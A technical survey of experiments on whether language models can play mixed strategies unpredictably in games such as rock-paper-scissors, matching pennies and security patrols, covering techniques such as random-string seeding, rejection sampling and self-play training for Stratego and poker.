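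The program had access to the model's probability for each move but not to the sampled move, which the sampler drew at temperature 1 with no top-k or top-p filter. A model that gave each move a probability of one third would therefore have won a third of the rounds and lost a third, on average.

West and Potts also had the models play hide-and-seek. The model hid in one of seven places, and the program searched the most likely one. If the model chose uniformly at random, the program would find it one time in seven.

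They tested Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, comparing each base model with four instruction-tuned versions. One was Meta's own, and the other three were the models produced after each stage of Tulu 3, an openly published training recipe: supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Each model played 500 games of ten rounds. The table shows the percentage of rounds that the program won.

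| | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect randomizer | 33.3 | 33.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| Base | 47.9 | 49.4 | 33.1 | 24.5 |
| Tulu, supervised fine-tuning | 51.4 | 47.7 | 59.1 | 46.9 |
| Tulu, DPO | 58.1 | 55.2 | 75.0 | 65.1 |
| Tulu, full recipe | 61.4 | 55.9 | 77.6 | 66.8 |
| Meta's tuned version | 57.8 | 67.1 | 56.5 | 69.0 |

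The program wins a round of rock-paper-scissors exactly when the model plays its most likely move, so those two columns also give that move's average probability. The base models were less predictable than the tuned models, but their play was still far from random, with an average probability of nearly one half for the most likely move.

In one column, a tuned model lost slightly fewer rounds than its 70B base model. But the base model also won more rounds, so its net loss was 15 rounds per hundred, compared with 21 for the fine-tuned version and 50 for Meta's. Across the three Tulu versions, losses rose with each stage of training in both games and at both sizes, and OLMo-2's frequency errors rose in the same order. Size had no consistent effect, since Meta's tuned version did worse at 70B than at the smaller size in both games, while the Tulu versions did better.

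These figures understate what an informed opponent could gain. The program maximized its chance of winning each round, which isn't always the best choice once losses are counted. Suppose a model plays rock 45 percent of the time, scissors 40 percent and paper 15 percent. The program would choose paper, which wins 45 percent of the time but loses 40 percent. Rock would be better, because it wins 40 percent of the time and loses only 15 percent. The program also ignored how its moves might influence the model's later ones.

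Every tuned model put more probability on its most likely move after a win or a tie than after a loss, while the base models showed no consistent pattern of this kind. The tuned models also avoided repeating numbers when asked for ten random whole numbers from 0 to 10. Their most common result was ten different numbers, which independent draws would produce only about once in 650 attempts.

The models in this experiment answered without reasoning first, so the program could read their probabilities in a single run.

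### Guarding four servers

Gu and colleagues tested three newer models, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on a security task. In the prompt, a patrol agent must choose one of four servers to inspect, selecting each with equal probability so that an adaptive attacker can't exploit it. The researchers sent this prompt 1,024 times, in separate calls.

The task comes from the theory of security games, in which an attacker studies a guard's habits before choosing a target. An attack fails only if the guard happens to inspect that server. If the guard inspects server i with probability pᵢ, the attacker should choose the server with the lowest probability, and will succeed with probability

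1 − min(pᵢ)

An even patrol holds the attacker to 75 percent. No patrol can do better, because the lowest of four probabilities that sum to one can't exceed a quarter.

The attacker succeeded in 96.6 percent of attacks against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9 percent against the other two models, compared with 75 percent against an even patrol. An even patrol stops one attack in four, Gemini 3 Flash stopped about one in 29, and the other two stopped about one in a thousand. A guard that always inspected the same server would stop none, so the models' sampling noise gave almost no protection. Because the prompt states both the probabilities and the reason for them, the models' failure was in carrying out the strategy.

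The experiment had no live attacker. Gu and colleagues counted the inspections and assumed that an attacker would target the server with the fewest. Choosing the target from the same calls that determine the score slightly favors the attacker, because one server will always come out lowest by chance. A perfectly even patrol would have scored about 77 percent by this method. Foster avoided this bias by splitting the replies in half, but it is tiny compared with these results. A live attacker who had identified the neglected server would have done just as well, since each call was independent and the model received no information about earlier attacks.

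### Long matches between language models

Another language model is a poor substitute for an opponent that predicts the model's moves. In *Playing games with Large language models*, Vidler and Walsh (2025) had GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, play rock-paper-scissors against itself for up to 1,000 rounds, with both players seeing the full history. With one prompt, which awards a point for a win and nothing for a tie or a loss, 87 percent of all moves were rock. Over 1,000 rounds, a player who always chose paper against such an opponent would have earned about 870 points. Two players choosing at random would have earned about 333 each, but the two GPT-4o-mini players scored 92 and 104.

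Vidler and Walsh suggest that the players were trying to avoid losses, because ties increased from 72 percent of the first 100 rounds to 81 percent of the rest. There is a simpler explanation. In those later rounds the players chose rock 89 percent of the time, paper 11 percent and scissors 1 percent. Two players who did this independently would tie with probability

0.89² + 0.11² + 0.01² ≈ 0.80

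so their shared preference for rock accounts for nearly all the ties.

Seeing the history made the overall move frequencies more even. Averaged over seven prompts, rock's share fell from 77 percent in single rounds to 40 percent in matches of 100 rounds. Asking the model to choose "randomly" had the opposite effect, raising rock's share from 75 to 90 percent in single rounds and from 35 to 57 percent in matches.

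*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) describes a similar tournament among six models, with 50 rounds for each pairing. It also includes bots that follow a fixed rule, such as repeating a move after a win and switching to the move that beats it after a loss. Bots like these test whether a model can exploit an opponent's pattern, but not whether it can hide its own, because they don't learn.

### Zero distance from equilibrium

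Lekeas and Stamatopoulos had four older open-weight models play matching pennies for 50 rounds, each against a copy of itself and against the others. The prompts gave the history and even stated that the equilibrium is 50-50. To score each match, the researchers compared how often the players chose each side with the equilibrium probabilities:

d = √(sum of the squared differences, over both players and both sides)

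If both players show heads half the time, all four differences are zero and so is d. If both always show heads, each difference is one half and d is √(4 × 0.25) = 1, the largest possible value in this game.

When the three larger models played against themselves, giving one-word answers at temperature 0.7, their matches ended with average distances of 0.06 or less. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters averaged 0.43. By this measure the larger models had almost solved the game, but they did so by alternating between heads and tails.

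At temperature 0, both copies of each larger model alternated in step, so their pennies kept matching. The player who wanted a match won all 50 rounds with Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, and 46 with Qwen2.5 32B. In all three matches, d was exactly zero.

The loser could have reversed the result by repeating one move. Here Even wants a match and Odd wants a mismatch, as before.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
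|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | H | T | H | T | H | T |
| Odd, alternating | H | T | H | T | H | T |
| Winner | Even | Even | Even | Even | Even | Even |
| Odd, repeating once in round 4 | H | T | H | H | T | H |
| Winner | Even | Even | Even | Odd | Odd | Odd |

After repeating a move once, Odd goes back to alternating, but out of step with Even, and wins for as long as Even keeps alternating. Odd's overall move frequencies hardly change.

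The models playing Odd had all the information they needed to notice Even's pattern, since their prompts showed the history and the correct payoffs, which reward a mismatch. Even was just as predictable and won only because the two copies had started making the same move each round, so it did not exploit them.

The same thing happened to a lesser degree with sampling. When different large models played each other at temperature 0.7, distances stayed at or below 0.04, yet the player trying to match finished as much as 64 points ahead, equivalent to winning 41 of 50 rounds. When the models reasoned step by step, the advantage moved to the other player in 11 of the 12 pairings. Reasoning also raised the larger models' average distances to between 0.25 and 0.59 when they played themselves. So by this measure, a player who lost all 50 rounds ranks above players whose order of moves may have been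 harder to predict.

Familiar games may also make the models look better than they are. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos generated 48 games with random payoffs and the neutral labels "Circle" and "Square". No model came close to equilibrium play in the twelve games that have only a mixed equilibrium. In five of these games, the smallest model at temperature 0 settled on the same pair of moves from the second round onward, so one player lost every remaining round even though its opponent kept making the same move.

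### What a predictor needs

West and Potts gave their program the exact prompt and fresh probabilities for every round, but most opponents would have only a record of past moves. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) reports live rock-paper-scissors matches of this kind between a language model and ten bots built to find patterns in an opponent's play. With a prompt designed to help it randomize, the model's average score stayed near zero, as an unpredictable player's would against any opponent.

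An opponent needs less data to detect a larger bias. A patrol that chooses evenly among four servers has about a 0.3 percent chance (0.75²⁰) of never visiting a particular server in 20 inspections. If it visits that server only once in a thousand inspections, as two of the Gemini models did, the chance is 98 percent. An attacker who could watch the patrol would quickly find a safe target. Smaller biases take much longer to find, as the earlier calculation for a 51-49 split showed.

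Records help only if they come from prompts like the one the model will see next. Guo, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Randomness*, tested this by asking 20 models, now old, to work out the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors and then choose a move. Each model did this in 100 separate calls, with no actual opponent. Every model correctly gave the equilibrium as playing each move one third of the time. The total variation distance between their choices and that equilibrium ranged from 0.107 for GPT-4 Turbo to 0.667 for Qwen 2.5 Max, the same distance as for a player who always makes the same move.

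Guo and colleagues then listed the three moves in all six possible orders and called GPT-4o 1,000 times for each order. It chose rock 43 percent of the time when the list read "rock, paper, scissors", and 92 percent of the time when it read "scissors, rock, paper". The results for each order were steady across batches of 100 calls, with rock chosen 38 to 50 times per batch for the first order and 89 to 96 times for the second.

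GPT-4o favored rock in all six orders of the moves, so an opponent who didn't know the order would still do well by playing paper. Eleven of the 20 models had this stable preference. GPT-4.5 was harder to predict because it tended to choose whatever beats the first move on the list. It chose paper about 70 percent of the time when rock came first, and rock about 75 percent of the time when scissors came first. An opponent who had learned to play scissors from the rock-first prompt would lose about three rounds in four under the scissors-first prompt.

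Most of the models Guo and colleagues tested also chose rock more often when the prompt cast them as a man and paper more often when it cast them as a woman. When meaningless strings replaced the names of the moves, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 favored the first option in the list, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 favored the middle one. Guo and colleagues warn that an adversary could use such preferences to manipulate a negotiating agent by choosing the order of the options. An opponent who does this can create a preference in the agent without having to predict an existing one.

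A predictor also needs the model's behavior to stay the same during the match. In another of Vidler and Walsh's 1,000-round games, the model played rock in 41 percent of the first 100 rounds and paper in 37 percent. In the remaining rounds, it played paper 53 percent of the time and rock 35 percent. An opponent who learned from the first 100 rounds to play paper would have won only 35 percent of the later ones, barely more than by guessing, while playing scissors would have won 53 percent.

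Even this calculation assumes that the model would have made the same moves against a different opponent. The history in the model's prompt would have been different, so it might have shifted sooner, later or toward another move. A program that reads fresh probabilities before every round avoids this problem, but it needs access to the full prompt.

### The risk of exploiting

An opponent who acts on a prediction stops playing its own equilibrium mixture, and so becomes predictable too. Suppose Even has shown heads in 60 percent of rounds of ordinary matching pennies, and Odd responds by always showing tails. Odd earns an average of 0.2 pennies a round as long as Even doesn't change. If Even switches to tails, Odd loses a penny every round, as much as it gained on average in five earlier rounds.

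Even could set this up as a trap. While Odd tosses a fair coin and collects data, Even's expected payoff is zero whatever it shows, so it loses nothing by faking a bias. More data wouldn't protect Odd, because the record would be accurate until Even changed its play.

Odd could hedge by showing tails only 60 percent of the time. Its average gain per round would then fall from 0.2 pennies to 0.04, and its largest possible average loss from 1 penny to 0.2. In matching pennies, hedging always reduces both by the same proportion, but in larger games it can reduce the possible loss by a larger proportion than the gain. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, studied this in Leduc hold'em, a miniature version of poker. Against one strongly biased opponent, a hedged strategy achieved 46 percent of the gain from a full best response while being only 6 percent as exploitable.

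Their method finds such strategies in four steps:

1. The program tracks how often the opponent takes each action, and treats a frequency as a weakness only when it is clearly outside the range around equilibrium.
2. It builds a cautious model of the opponent from the smallest deviations that the data support.
3. It solves a version of the game in which the opponent follows this model with probability p and otherwise plays as well as it can.
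4. It calculates the exploitability of the resulting strategy and plays it only if that is within a fixed limit, here 0.15 chips a hand.

The last step protects the program even if its model of the opponent is wrong. Li and Huang tested this with an opponent that began with large deviations from equilibrium across many decisions, then switched to a best response once the program tried to exploit them. The program lost an average of 0.009 chips a hand, compared with 1.25 without the limit.

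The best response to a slightly biased opponent can be especially exploitable. Among the opponents for which Li and Huang compared responses, the least biased had the most exploitable best response, at about 3 chips a hand, roughly half the maximum possible in the game. Against a player close to equilibrium, many actions are nearly tied, and a best response always picks the one that is slightly better, so it gives up almost all of its randomness for a small gain.

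Playing safely greatly reduced the program's gains. Across 24 flawed opponents, it gained an average of 0.209 chips a hand by the end of a match, compared with 1.169 for a player who knew each opponent's strategy exactly. It was also slow to exploit opponents whose small errors were spread over many decisions. It needed about 1,000 observations to confirm that an opponent took an action 28 percent of the time instead of 10 percent, because its test checked 30 frequencies at once and ignored any deviation of less than 10 percentage points. It began exploiting only one of 12 such opponents within 800 hands and seven within 5,000.

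These opponents were programs with known strategies, and Li and Huang could compute every equilibrium. An opponent facing a language-model agent often wouldn't know the agent's strategy or be able to compute the equilibria. It might reasonably assume that a bias is left over from training and isn't a trap, but it couldn't confirm this from a record of moves alone. If it hedged against a trap, that could protect an agent whose errors are small and scattered. An agent that plays rock nine times out of ten would get much less protection, because the opponent can do well against it even with a heavily hedged response.

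## Turning sampling noise into a deliberate draw

A biased coin is still partly random, and simple arithmetic can turn several of its flips into one fair flip. If the same arithmetic works on a model's tokens, an agent that strongly prefers rock in rock-paper-scissors could play each move a third of the time using only its own sampling noise.

### Two ways to make a fair coin

When Jang and colleagues asked gpt-4o to flip a coin in 200 separate calls, it answered heads about 85 percent of the time. The mathematician John von Neumann found a way to get fair flips from such a coin. Flip it twice. Count heads then tails as "heads", and tails then heads as "tails". If the two flips match, discard them and start again. The two mixed orders are equally likely:

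P(heads, tails) = 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275

P(tails, heads) = 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275

The result is exactly fair, and nobody needs to know the coin's bias. But the method discards many flips. A pair is usable with probability 0.255, so a fair result takes about 3.9 pairs on average, or roughly eight flips.

Producing one fair flip from a coin that lands heads with probability p takes 1 / (p(1 − p)) flips on average, and this number grows quickly as the coin becomes more biased. With the 14.75-nat gap that Jang and colleagues measured for their 70-30 prompt, one fair flip would take about 2.5 million calls.

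Another method uses a fixed number of flips but is only approximately fair. Suppose a model writes ten independent bits, each of which is 1 with probability 0.8, and a program checks their *parity*, meaning whether the number of 1s is even or odd. To calculate the odds, give each 0 the value +1 and each 1 the value −1. The product of all ten values is +1 if the number of 1s is even and −1 if it is odd. A single value averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and for independent bits the average of the product is the product of the averages:

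P(even) − P(odd) = (−0.6)¹⁰ ≈ 0.006

The probability of an even count is therefore about 0.503. In ordinary matching pennies, an opponent could gain 0.6 pennies a round against a player who used one of these bits directly, but only 0.006 against a player who used the parity of ten bits. Each extra bit multiplies the remaining bias by 0.6. The bits can also have different biases, whereas von Neumann's method requires both flips in a pair to have the same bias.

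A player can combine fair bits to get other probabilities. In the uneven version of matching pennies, Even should show heads with probability 3/8. Three fair bits give a binary number from 0 to 7, so Even can show heads on 0, 1 or 2. To take an action with probability 1/3, a player can draw two bits to get a number from 0 to 3, draw both again after a 3, and take the action if the result is 0.

Both methods can fail if the flips depend on each other. If a model alternates between heads and tails, every pair is the same, and von Neumann's method always returns the same side. Parity fails on the sequences in which Gemma 4 chose each letter exactly five times in ten decisions, because the count is always odd. Separate calls avoid this problem if the temperature is above zero. At temperature 0, the model repeats one answer, so von Neumann's method discards every pair and the parity never changes.

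### Writing a random string first

*String Seed of Thought*, a paper from Sakana AI, fits the whole procedure into a single reply. The prompt tells the model to write a random string, use all of it to decide between the options, and then answer. It leaves the choice of calculation to the model.

Suppose the string is "k7Q", although the models' strings are much longer. Computers represent these characters by the codes 107, 55 and 81, which add to 243. To simulate a fair coin flip, the model can divide the sum by 2 and answer tails because the remainder is 1. To choose heads with probability 0.3, it can divide by 10 and answer heads if the remainder is 0, 1 or 2. Here the remainder is 3, so the answer is tails.

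With two equally likely options, this is the parity method. Each character's code acts as a biased bit, odd or even, and the remainder is the parity of their sum. The paper proves more generally that, for any number of options, the remainder approaches a uniform distribution as the string grows, provided that the characters are independent and most of them are not too heavily biased.

The researchers had another model classify how DeepSeek-R1 used its strings. DeepSeek-R1 usually added up the character codes when the probabilities were equal, and often used a *rolling hash* when they were unequal. A rolling hash multiplies each code by a different power of a fixed number before adding, so the order of the characters also affects the result.

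The main test covered five models, all now old, and five sets of stated probabilities as targets. It called each model 1,000 separate times per target, in batches of 100. The comparison prompt also had the model reason before answering, so any improvement over it came from the string. The table shows total variation distance from the target for two of the five targets, a 30-70 coin and a choice among nine options, one with probability 0.36 and the others with 0.08 each.

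| | Coin, no string | Coin, string | Nine options, no string | Nine options, string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.297 | 0.062 | 0.638 | 0.245 |
| GPT-4o | 0.300 | 0.108 | 0.633 | 0.222 |
| o4-mini-high | 0.280 | 0.131 | 0.230 | 0.148 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.296 | 0.045 | 0.609 | 0.109 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.262 | 0.043 | 0.458 | 0.137 |
| Random number generator | | 0.040 | | 0.128 |

A model that always gave the most likely answer would have errors of 0.30 and 0.64, so most of these models were hardly randomizing without the string. With the string, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 were about as accurate as a program drawing random numbers, whose error comes entirely from the small batches. The other three improved a lot, but their errors were still too large for chance to explain.

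The string made one result slightly worse, raising QwQ-32B's error on a fair coin from 0.050 to 0.066. Of 1,000 replies examined, 947 had strings that began with "7". The model used only the first character in 50 replies, and 45 of those strings began with "7", which led to 43 tails and 2 heads. Without these cases, the results were close to even. A bias in one character has little effect if the model uses the whole string in its calculation, but it directly biases the answer if the model uses only that character.

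The characters also need to be roughly independent. In 5,000 of DeepSeek-R1's strings, whether one character's code was odd or even gave almost no information about the next one's. This check covered only characters up to three places apart, so it could miss a quota that holds over the whole string, like Gemma 4's five of each letter. The accurate final frequencies are better evidence that no such quota distorted the results much.

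### Rock-paper-scissors against pattern-finding programs

Using this method, the model broke even against ten rock-paper-scissors bots. Each match had 100 rounds, with a win adding one point and a loss subtracting one. The bots saw every earlier move by both players, but the language model saw none. Besides the string prompt, one prompt told the model to choose moves from the Nash equilibrium, and another told it to play to win and vary its moves.

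The model scored lower when the prompt only mentioned the equilibrium than it did with the string, and it lost consistently when it chose freely. As in one-shot games, mentioning the equilibrium was not enough.

Breaking even over ten matches can't rule out a small weakness. A perfectly random player's average over ten such matches would typically differ from zero by about 2.6 points, so a bias that lost the model two points per 100 rounds would not show. Hiding the history from the model also made the task easier, because its moves were then independent draws from one distribution and the bots could exploit only their overall frequencies.

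### Longer strings and longer reasoning

When the researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 for a string of 8 characters, its error on the nine-option target was 0.45. The error fell to 0.14 with 24 characters, then rose to 0.26 with 128. In theory a longer string should always help, but the model also has to do the arithmetic, and the researchers attribute the rise to calculation mistakes on long strings.

The method also doesn't work for some small models, because it requires arithmetic. Qwen3-8B improved on all five targets, but Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B did worse on a fair coin with the string than without it. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with more training in reasoning improved on all five, so whether the method works doesn't depend only on size.

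Reasoning length also matters. The researchers had s1.1-32B, a model whose reasoning length they could control, write a string and use it to derive a whole number from 0 to 127. Across 1,000 numbers per setting, the results were much more evenly distributed with up to 30,000 tokens of reasoning than with 512.

Longer reasoning does not reliably help when the model has no random string to work on. Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, asked models for biased coin flips and varied the length of the explanation before each answer from 0 to 500 words. Llama 3.1 became slightly more accurate with longer explanations, but GPT-4.1-nano and Qwen2.5 showed no consistent improvement and sometimes got worse. Extra length probably helps more with a string because each added random character can change the remainder, while a longer argument about a coin can still reach the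 same answer every time.

### Why a sampling algorithm can still fail

Jang and colleagues tried ten prompts on gpt-4o, including one that walked the model through a correct sampling algorithm. The table shows the mean total variation distance over five targets.

| What the prompt added or requested | Mean error |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the plain request | 0.52 |
| A report of the model's past frequencies | 0.47 |
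| An apology for unclear instructions | 0.48 |
| A report of what "the assistant" had done wrong | 0.50 |
| A warning about repeating one answer | 0.52 |
| Twenty examples in the right proportions | 0.50 |
| Silent step-by-step reasoning | 0.43 |
| A sampling algorithm to carry out | 0.48 |
| A list of 20 draws | 0.03 |
| The probabilities, for a program to sample from | 0.03 |

The model did not draw at random with either of the accurate prompts. With the last prompt, a program made the draw. With the list prompt, the model listed items in the right proportions but in almost the same order every time, so an opponent who had read one list could predict most of the next. In a separate run with a one-item list, the error returned.

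In this algorithm, the model divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one range per option, each as wide as that option's probability. It then picks a random number u between 0 and 1 and answers with the option whose range contains u. For a 70-30 choice between A and B, it should answer A if u is below 0.7.

In 200 calls with the 70-30 target, every u the model wrote was between 0.23 and 0.65. It followed the rule correctly and answered A every time. Its u values were unevenly distributed on the other four targets too. On two of these, most of the model's answers didn't match its own u. The mismatch rate was 62.5 percent for an even choice among five options and 80 percent for an uneven one.

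Jang and colleagues conclude that algorithmic reasoning can't fix the problem because it relies on the same biased source. This explains their result well, but the string experiments show that the conclusion is too broad. With both the string and the algorithm, the model drew on a biased source and then did arithmetic, yet GPT-4o's error was 0.108 on a 30-70 coin with the string and 0.300 on the 70-30 choice with the algorithm. Both tests ran at temperature 1.

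Comparing u with 0.7 only tests whether u is below 0.7. It was in all 200 calls, so the variation between 0.23 and 0.65 had no effect on the answer. A remainder changes with every character in the string, so many small, uneven choices contribute to it, and their biases shrink when multiplied together. A 24-character string also gives the sampler many more chances to vary the outcome than u, which takes only a few tokens to write.

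The 50-token reply limit in Jang and colleagues' standard setup may have played a part, since it would leave little room for a string and a long sum. The two studies also used different wording and labels, and nobody has compared the two calculations under otherwise identical conditions. Jang and colleagues gave the algorithm only to gpt-4o, so its effect on newer models is unknown.

### Randomness from outside the model

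The arithmetic in Jang and colleagues' algorithm works if u comes from a program. Gu and colleagues put a random number between 0 and 1 in the prompt and asked the model for a sample from a stated distribution. In one example, Qwen3-32B received 0.639 and had to pick one of seven colors with equal probability. It divided the interval into seven equal parts and picked purple, the fifth color on the list, because 0.639 falls in the fifth part (0.639 × 7 is about 4.5).

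For digits chosen with equal probability, Qwen3 models with 4 billion or more parameters passed the same kind of statistical test that models had failed when drawing directly. All four sizes had a p-value of 0.23, which suggests that they converted the same supplied numbers in the same way. Only models with at least 8 billion parameters passed for a bell curve, which requires harder arithmetic. Foster similarly found that models followed stated probabilities almost perfectly once they could request a random number.

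A supplied string can be less convenient for a model than a supplied number. *String Seed of Thought* reports that DeepSeek-R1 became more accurate when a program put a fresh random string in each prompt, but when the target probabilities were unequal, it was even more accurate with a string it wrote itself. The paper suggests that the model writes strings that are easier for it to calculate with.

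Gu and colleagues also gave models the code of a pseudo-random generator and a seed, and had them work through the steps without running the code. Qwen3-8B produced the correct digit 97.5 percent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94.3 percent. When the models had to pick the seed themselves, the bias came back because they kept picking the same few. A model that uses only ten seeds can get at most ten different results, however complicated the calculation.

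Running code did not always help either. When Gemini models wrote and ran Python to draw a number, independent runs returned the same results, probably because the environment fixed the seed. Telling the model to use the current time as a seed helped, but Gemini 2.5 did not always follow the instruction, and calls made at nearly the same moment could still return certain numbers too often. Gu and colleagues propose giving models a sampling tool that keeps its state between calls.

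Xiao and colleagues use outside randomness in another way. In *verbalized rejection sampling*, the prompt contains a candidate, 0 or 1, from a fair coin flip, along with the target probabilities. The model only decides whether to accept the candidate. If it rejects one, the procedure continues with a new candidate until the model accepts. The correct probability of accepting a candidate x is

A(x) = P(x) / (M × Q(x))

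where P is the target distribution, Q is the distribution of candidates, and M is the largest value of P(x) / Q(x), which keeps A(x) from exceeding 1.

Suppose the target probability of a 1 is 0.3. The model should accept every 0, and accept a 1 with probability 3/7. Out of 14 candidates, it would then accept, on average, seven 0s and three 1s, which is the right proportion.

This can work better than asking for the answer directly, even though the model still has to randomize when it sees a 1. One reason is that an error in the acceptance probability causes a smaller error in the output. If the model accepts 1s with probability 0.53 instead of 0.43, the share of 1s among accepted candidates rises only from 30 to about 35 percent. Another is that the fair coin supplies some of the randomness. For a target of one half, it supplies all of it, because the model should accept every candidate.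 But the method doesn't help if the model always rejects 1s because rejecting is the more likely decision, since the output is then always 0.

Xiao and colleagues tested 101 target probabilities from 0 to 1. Averaged over four wordings of the target, the mean error of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters fell from 19.6 percentage points with direct requests to 6.0 with rejection sampling. With 100 draws per target, even a perfect sampler would miss by about 3 points. Llama's error with direct requests was 25 points when the prompt gave only the probability of a 1, and 12 points with the best wording, which gave both probabilities. The best wording differed between models, but rejection sampling reduced the bias in all four models tested.

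### What an opponent with the weights can still predict

A string in the model's own reply needs no outside randomness, but it is only as unpredictable as the sampler that produces it. An opponent who has the model's weights, prompt and sampling settings, but not the seed or the reply, can estimate the action probabilities by running a copy of the model. If the method works well, knowing these probabilities gives the opponent no advantage.

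An opponent with a copy of the agent can find any leftover bias more easily than one who only watches it play. Detecting a 51-49 split takes about 23,000 rounds, and the opponent can run them all on the copy before the first real round. The published tests are less sensitive. With 1,000 draws, the measured share of heads typically differs from the true share by about 1.5 percentage points, so a bias of that size could go unnoticed.

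The opponent can also examine the strings themselves. If the model writes one particular string with probability 0.6, and always uses the same calculation, some action must have a probability of at least 0.6. *String Seed of Thought* includes a guarantee based on how often strings repeat. Let C be the probability that two independently written strings are identical, and M the number of equally likely actions. If the rule for turning strings into actions is itself a random choice from a suitable family of hash functions, the average total variation distance from an even split is at most

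½ √(M × C)

With two actions, and strings that match in one of every million pairs, this is about 0.0007. The opponent can know the rule, and the characters can depend on each other as long as earlier ones never make a later one too predictable.

The guarantee requires the rule to be independent of the string. In the experiments, the model wrote the string first and then chose the rule, so it could have chosen one that led to its preferred action. The accurate frequencies of the best models suggest that this rarely happened. A developer could remove the risk by drawing a rule in advance and stating it in the prompt, or by having a program do the arithmetic.

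At temperature 0, an opponent who has the model's weights and prompts can rerun it and, if the computation repeats exactly, get the same output. The researchers had s1.1-32B write 100 strings in sequence at temperature 0, with the earlier strings in each prompt, and found that longer reasoning made the strings harder to compress. They take this as a sign that reasoning can produce complex strings without sampling noise. But compressibility doesn't show whether such an opponent could predict the strings, because it measures how random a text looks without information about its origin.

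At any temperature, an opponent who can read the reply can add up the character codes without the model. The agent therefore has to hide its string until the opponent has committed to a move, and write a new string for every round.

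## Policies trained to randomize, and the case of poker

A model that randomizes with a random string or a supplied number needs an extra step to get from its own output to a fair draw. Training could remove that step by making the model's sampled outputs follow the equilibrium mixture. Game-playing neural networks have come close to this, but only with training that does more than reward winning.

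### Networks that learn to mix

In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different strengths and learns what an opponent's piece is only when it attacks or is attacked. A player with predictable habits gives away its hidden pieces. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder et al., 2022) describes DeepNash, a network that learned the game entirely by playing against itself.

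DeepNash reads the position, computes a logit for each legal action, applies the softmax and samples. Its probabilities form a behavioral strategy, just as a language model's token probabilities do. (It sees only the last 40 moves and a summary of what each piece could still be, so it doesn't strictly have perfect recall.)

Rewarding wins is not enough to produce the right probabilities, because every action in an equilibrium mixture wins equally often. In matching pennies, the players can cycle instead if each gradually shifts toward whichever side currently wins more often. Suppose Even starts at 60 percent heads and Odd at 50 percent. Odd moves toward tails to exploit Even, which makes tails better for Even too. When Even gets down to 50 percent heads, Odd is showing tails 60 percent of the time, so Even keeps shifting until it favors tails, and Odd then turns back toward heads. If the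 steps are tiny, the players circle the equilibrium at the same distance forever. If the steps are larger, they overshoot and drift outward. Holeček and Lisý (2026) note in *NashDreamer* that the learning rules behind standard single-agent methods also cycle this way in larger games.

For many learning rules, the average of the strategies used during training approaches equilibrium. A program could save every version of the network and pick one at random before each game, which would be a mixed strategy over networks. Perolat and colleagues point out that saving every version takes a lot of memory and that training another network to imitate the average introduces errors.

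DeepNash's training instead penalizes each player for moving away from a reference strategy. As with the penalty for moving away from a base model, learning settles at a point where

new probability ∝ reference probability × exp(expected payoff / η)

and η is the strength of the penalty. That point is usually not an equilibrium of the original game, so the method makes it the new reference and repeats the process. The researchers illustrate this with matching pennies, an η of 0.2 and a reference that almost always shows heads. The table gives each player's percentage of heads. The first two rows are theirs, and the formula gives the rest.

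| | Even | Odd |
|---|---|---|
| Starting reference | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| After round 1 | 89.6 | 26.3 |
| After round 2 | 47 | 39 |
| After round 3 | 48 | 50 |
| After round 4 | 50 | 50 |

The reference has to move, because with a fixed one learning would stop at the first round, where Even still shows heads 89.6 percent of the time and an informed opponent could win 0.79 pennies a round. If the fixed reference were an even split, the result would be a quantal response equilibrium with λ = 1/η, which an informed opponent can also exploit in games whose equilibrium mixes actions unevenly. The penalty used to train language models often has a fixed reference too, so it can preserve the reference's biases even in self-play.

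The softmax caused another problem for DeepNash because it never gives an action a probability of exactly zero. An opponent could make harmless moves and wait for a blunder. If the network has a 0.1 percent chance of blundering on each move, it has about a 10 percent chance of blundering within 100 moves. The researchers therefore fine-tuned DeepNash with a rule that removes actions with probabilities below 0.03 and rounds the remaining probabilities to multiples of 1/32. The rule prevents rare mistakes, but it would also eliminate a bluff with an equilibrium probability of 1 percent.

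### Testing a policy that nobody can solve

Nobody can compute DeepNash's exploitability, because finding a best response in Stratego is too hard. The evidence is its record against people on Gravon, an online games server, where 42 wins in 50 ranked matches placed it third.

A later system, Ataraxos, faced a more demanding test. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, trained it by matching the size of each update to the strength of the penalty and shrinking both over time, to damp the cycling. It then played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. They told him that the program would not adapt to him, so he was free to look for weaknesses to exploit. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. This suggests that it had no large pattern a skilled person could find quickly, but 20 games are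 too few to reveal a small bias.

*NashPG* (2025) computes exploitability exactly for smaller games such as Kuhn poker, which has 12 information sets, and Leduc hold'em, which has 936. For full-size poker, it reports how much a second network gains after 10,000 updates of training against the original network. That figure is a lower bound on exploitability, since a better opponent might gain more.

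These measurements have complicated the claim that ordinary reinforcement learning fails in such games. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) compared training methods in over 7,000 runs on five large games in which they could compute exploitability exactly. Specialized methods did no better than generic *policy gradient* methods, which raise the probability of actions that turn out better than expected. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that policy gradients with a suitable penalty come close to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

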